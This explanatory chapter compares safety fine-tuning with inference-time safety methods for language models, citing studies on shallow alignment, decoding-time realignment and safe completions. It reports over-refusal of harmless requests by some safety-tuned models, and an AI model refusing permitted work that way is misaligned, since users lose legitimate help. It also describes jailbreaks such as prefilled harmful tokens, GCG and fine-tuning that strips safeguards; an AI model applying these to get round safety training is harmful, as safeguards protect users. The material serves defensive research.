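Safety fine-tuning builds safer behaviour into the model's weights, so nothing extra has to run during generation. In theory, training and inference-time methods can target the same distribution of responses, but they approximate it in different ways and with different errors.

### The same target in theory

Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score. A KL penalty keeps the new model close to the one that entered this stage, so training tries to maximise

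average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The best possible solution gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

p(y|x) × exp(r/β) / Z

where p(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, r is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the soft tilt used to choose tokens by predicted safety, with λ = 1/β and complete responses in place of tokens.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for answering and 1 for refusing. Fine-tuning with β = 0.5 multiplies the weight of refusing by e², or about 7.39, which raises its probability to 65%. Tilting the original model's probabilities for complete responses at inference with λ = 2 gives the same 65%.

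In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) add that the formula also works in reverse, so any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, however its developers trained it. The reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability for that response to the starting model's.

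### Why the results differ

Token-by-token methods usually rely on V, a score for unfinished text that assumes the original model will write the rest. Suppose token A leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while token B always leads to 0.5. Both have a V of 0.5, so tilting by V leaves their relative odds unchanged. With λ = 5, the exact solution would raise the odds of A over B about sixfold, because it would also favor the better continuation after A.

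A trained model can learn to allow for its own later choices, since the reward depends on its complete responses. But it learns from a limited set of prompts, and optimisation can fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts at safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt reached a perfect training score without changing what the model wrote, even for prompts it had trained on.

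The training score compares two fixed responses, but the model's behaviour depends on which first token it picks. If training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, the score improves a lot even though the model still complies almost every time.

Chittepu and colleagues compared their best-of-N method with Safe-RLHF, a training method built on the same constrained objective. Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both sets of graders, and best-of-N came fairly close. The trained graders rated best-of-N more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and about as harmless. But best-of-N has to generate 20 responses for every one it returns, while Safe-RLHF generates only one.

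### Refusal training mostly changes the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training has its effect. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then fed each answer to a safety-trained model and its pretrained version, and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position.

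For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the predictions of the safety-trained and pretrained versions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version predicted the next words much as the pretrained version did. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

In a second test, Llama-2-7B without any safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 2.1% when its responses had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained model had already learned how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could get good test results just by making that opening likely.

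Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse anywhere but at the start of a response. People who write example responses don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama on responses that recover after a bad start. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse straight after the request, and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The delayed refusals make incoherent text, because the answer breaks off mid-instruction and apologises. These examples are useful because neither people nor the model would normally write them. The researchers also mixed in ordinary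 requests with Llama's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the temperature and other decoding settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

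The model's win rate on the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Models that produce reset tokens learn from similar examples, but they discard the bad start instead of apologising partway through it.

Models from after 2024 have this problem too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, deep into a response, standard DPO suppressed harmful text much less than a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged training increased the average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

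Only the effect on the model's output seems to be shallow, not the model's ability to recognise harm. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the Any-Depth Alignment marker, they found that the signal of harm in the activations became clearer as responses got longer.

Inference-time methods that borrow a safe model's probabilities can inherit its shallow safety alignment. Chawla and colleagues varied how many tokens AlignBeam mixes. Mixing three tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%, and going beyond six added only about 4 points across two benchmarks.

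### Retraining the large model or a small helper

Wang and colleagues' Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding uses Qi's recovery examples to train a small helper model, TinyLlama, instead of the model it protects. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large models themselves on such examples, which allows a direct comparison. The attack in this comparison supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

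| Measure | Original model | Large model fine-tuned | Decoding with the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama2-7B | 34.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Attack success, Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests, Llama2-7B | 20.0% | 29.6% | 20.8% |
| GSM8K maths score, Llama2-7B | 15.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GSM8K maths score, Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | 11.0% | 22.4% |

Fine-tuning worsened answers to harmless requests more than one would expect from Qi's AlpacaEval result, particularly in Vicuna, where it more than halved the maths score. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a change meant for harmful requests can affect unrelated skills, whereas the decoding method can reduce the helper's influence on maths problems.

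The developers of the decoding method made this comparison, and they may have tuned their method more carefully than the alternative. They also describe the maths score as ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, so it may not show how many answers were correct. On Vicuna, fine-tuning did slightly better against other kinds of jailbreak. The decoding method also still depends on safety training, though of a smaller model.

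Other safety training also commonly causes over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7B reasoning model. Both responded safely to every openly harmful request, but their refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one and 36.4% in the other. AlignBeam caused a similar increase in Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.6% to 40.0%, without changing its weights.

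### Steering compared with training

If fine-tuning strengthens a direction that already exists in a model's activations, steering along that direction should reproduce part of the effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested this on how often a model relies on a supplied document instead of memory, which is not a safety behaviour. The original model relied on the document in 46.7% of test items, the steered model in 58.4% and a DPO-trained model in 75.9%. Steering therefore recovered 40% of the gain from training, but at a strength that moved the output further from the original model's than the paper's limit allowed. Within that limit, it recovered 35%. A well-written prompt did about as well as steering.

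Developers can also steer a model while it trains and then remove the steering. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) did this during reinforcement learning on maths problems to make the model try more varied solutions. Without this training, steering Qwen3-1.7B during generation raised its average maths score only from 18.7% to 18.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 25.5%, and adding steering during training raised it to 30.3%, with no steering needed afterwards.

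Neither study measured safety. Steering may recover more there, because a single direction controls refusals unusually well. Side effects are still a concern. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of lost ability in two Gemma models. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, but none had a better overall balance of intended effect and side effects.

### Changing the strength without retraining

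Choosing β for a training run is partly guesswork. If it is too high, the model barely changes, and if it is too low, the model learns to exploit the reward and its writing suffers. Testing ten values normally takes ten training runs, but *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed how to test them with one.

Because the log ratio between the trained and starting models equals r/β plus a constant, multiplying that ratio by m has the same effect as training with β/m. For each token, the system therefore uses

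new logits = starting model + m × (trained model − starting model)

Setting m = 0 gives the starting model, and m = 1 gives the trained one. In the earlier example, m = 0.5 gives a refusal probability of 40% and m = 2 gives 93%. The equivalence is exact for complete responses but approximate when the system applies it one token at a time.

On a Reddit summarisation task, models realigned with the approximation performed similarly to models retrained at the matching β, even when m was above 1. Realignment also showed that the original β of 0.1 had been too high, and retraining confirmed this.

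In one example, the chat model Zephyr-7B was asked how to make a fake credit card. At m = 0 it gave instructions. At m = 1/6 its answer expressed disapproval of crime and then gave a general overview, and at m = 1 it advised against making one. At m = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the sentence became incoherent.

Both models must run for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a good strength and then retraining once at that strength. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to match the combined probabilities, which builds the mixture into the weights more directly.

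Emulated fine-tuning, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues, adds the difference between two small models to a large one. For example, it can add the difference between the chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B to the pretrained Llama-2-70B. SecDecoding later used the same arithmetic for safety.

Mitchell and colleagues also fine-tuned one 7B model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two models' differences from the pretrained model in varying proportions. This produced a smooth trade-off curve without further training. Replacing the 7B pretrained model with the 70B one improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, as graded by GPT-4. Running three models is slow, but speculative sampling made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast. The 256 prompts were single-turn requests without added jailbreaks, so the curves show control over ordinary behaviour more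 than resistance to attack.

### Training a model to follow a stated priority

Training can also make a model easier to control at inference, as with the fine-tuned version of goal prioritization. *Goal-Conditioned DPO* (Maeng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to teach a similar priority. The model learns to prefer a refusal when the system prompt describes a "good bot" and a harmful answer to the same question when it describes a "bad bot". When the model is deployed, the developer always supplies the "good bot" prompt.

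The method cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 67.1% to 5.0%, and Maeng and colleagues report no loss of general performance. Building the data and training took less than six hours, using one GPU at a time. The training pairs contain plain questions without jailbreak text, so the model generalised to jailbreaks. But the 120 test questions and 400 training questions all come from AdvBench. As with the earlier method, someone else could also supply the harmful instruction, here the "bad bot" prompt.

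### Safe completions

A choice between complying and refusing works badly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. In 2025, OpenAI changed its training so that the reward depends on the response instead of on whether the model correctly refused. The reward for a response is

helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without operational detail scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Small violations lower the safety score less than severe ones do.

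Before this stage, the model learns from examples to answer directly, give a safe completion, or refuse and redirect the user. To make the examples, the developers add the safety policy to each prompt and have a reasoning model consult it while answering. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answer, which moves the effect of a long safety instruction into its weights.

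The o3 model had fully answered the more innocent-sounding of the two fireworks prompts. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, declined to give currents or circuit values in response to the same prompt. It pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of the two smaller models, the one trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others.

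People also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names:

| Model | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

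The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than the GPT-5 comparison, because GPT-5 is also a more capable model. The helpfulness gains on malicious prompts, over one point on a four-point scale, partly reflect how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The automatic grader gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3, and training rewarded offering such alternatives. The human comparisons are more convincing. But the prompts were sampled from users, so the results provide little evidence about determined attackers. In the controlled pair, the model trained with the method also did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

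Inference-time methods can imitate part of this. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Deciding how much detail is safe in a particular answer is harder to express as a fixed direction or a list of favoured tokens, so training seems better suited to it.

### Who can remove a safeguard

With a hosted model, the provider runs the filters and decoding software, so users can try to evade them but can't switch them off. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model with ordinary software that lacks these safeguards, which takes no skill or training.

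Safety training stays in the downloaded weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, so safety training that mainly affects those tokens is easy to undo. Training on examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal made the safety training somewhat harder to remove, but harmful fine-tuning still worked.

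Some users remove safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning the same Llama model to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, though Gemma's rate hardly changed. Qi and colleagues reduced the problem with a training objective that penalises changes to the first five tokens. With this objective, Llama's rate was 3.2% after summarisation training, with nearly the same summary quality, and 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose this objective on its customers, but someone with their own copy of the weights can train without it.

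*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning on harmless tasks. With little training data, all six left models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. With more data, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO made them increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on unsafe responses, mostly prevented this. The researchers also credit KL penalties with limiting the damage, but their averages don't clearly support this. Across all amounts of maths training data, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with a KL penalty and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

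### Choosing between them, or using both

| | Inference-time intervention | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustability | The developer can change the strength for each user or request | Mostly fixed, unless the model has learned to follow a control such as a system prompt |
| Cost per response | From almost nothing for a probe to several times normal generation | Usually none |
| Cost of updating | Low for a prompt or threshold, higher for a new classifier or helper model | A new training run and new tests of the whole model |
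| Harmless prompts | Over-refusal and false interventions, though selective methods leave most responses unchanged | Over-refusal, and possible losses on unrelated tasks |
| Removal by users of a hosted model | Not possible directly | Possible through a fine-tuning service, if it lacks protections |
| Removal when weights are public | Run the model without it | A few training steps |

Training makes most sense for behaviour that a developer wants in every response, because the computation is done only once. If a training run uses as much computation as generating a million responses, and a classifier adds 1% to the computation for each response, the classifier will have used more than the training run after 100 million responses. A popular service may generate that many in a day. Training is also the only one of the two that offers any protection once people download the weights and run them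 with ordinary software.

Inference-time methods are better suited to rules that change. Xu and colleagues argue that training is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. A provider can change a threshold the same day, apply it only to some users, and reverse the change if harmless requests start to fail. This advantage is smaller when the method depends on a trained component. Retraining also isn't always slow. Goal-conditioned DPO took a few GPU hours on a small model, although a large commercial model also needs extensive testing after its weights change.

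Many inference-time methods, such as forcing the token "I" or inserting SafeNudge's hidden sentence, depend on the model's safety training. Developers can also use inference-time results to guide training, for example by testing a method at several strengths during decoding and then training the best one into the weights.

Combining these techniques with refusal training can also stop attacks that one of them alone would miss. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%. In practice, the failures are often related. A method that uses the protected model to judge its own answer may miss the same disguised request that got past its refusal training, while a classifier trained separately on real attacks has a better chance of catching it.
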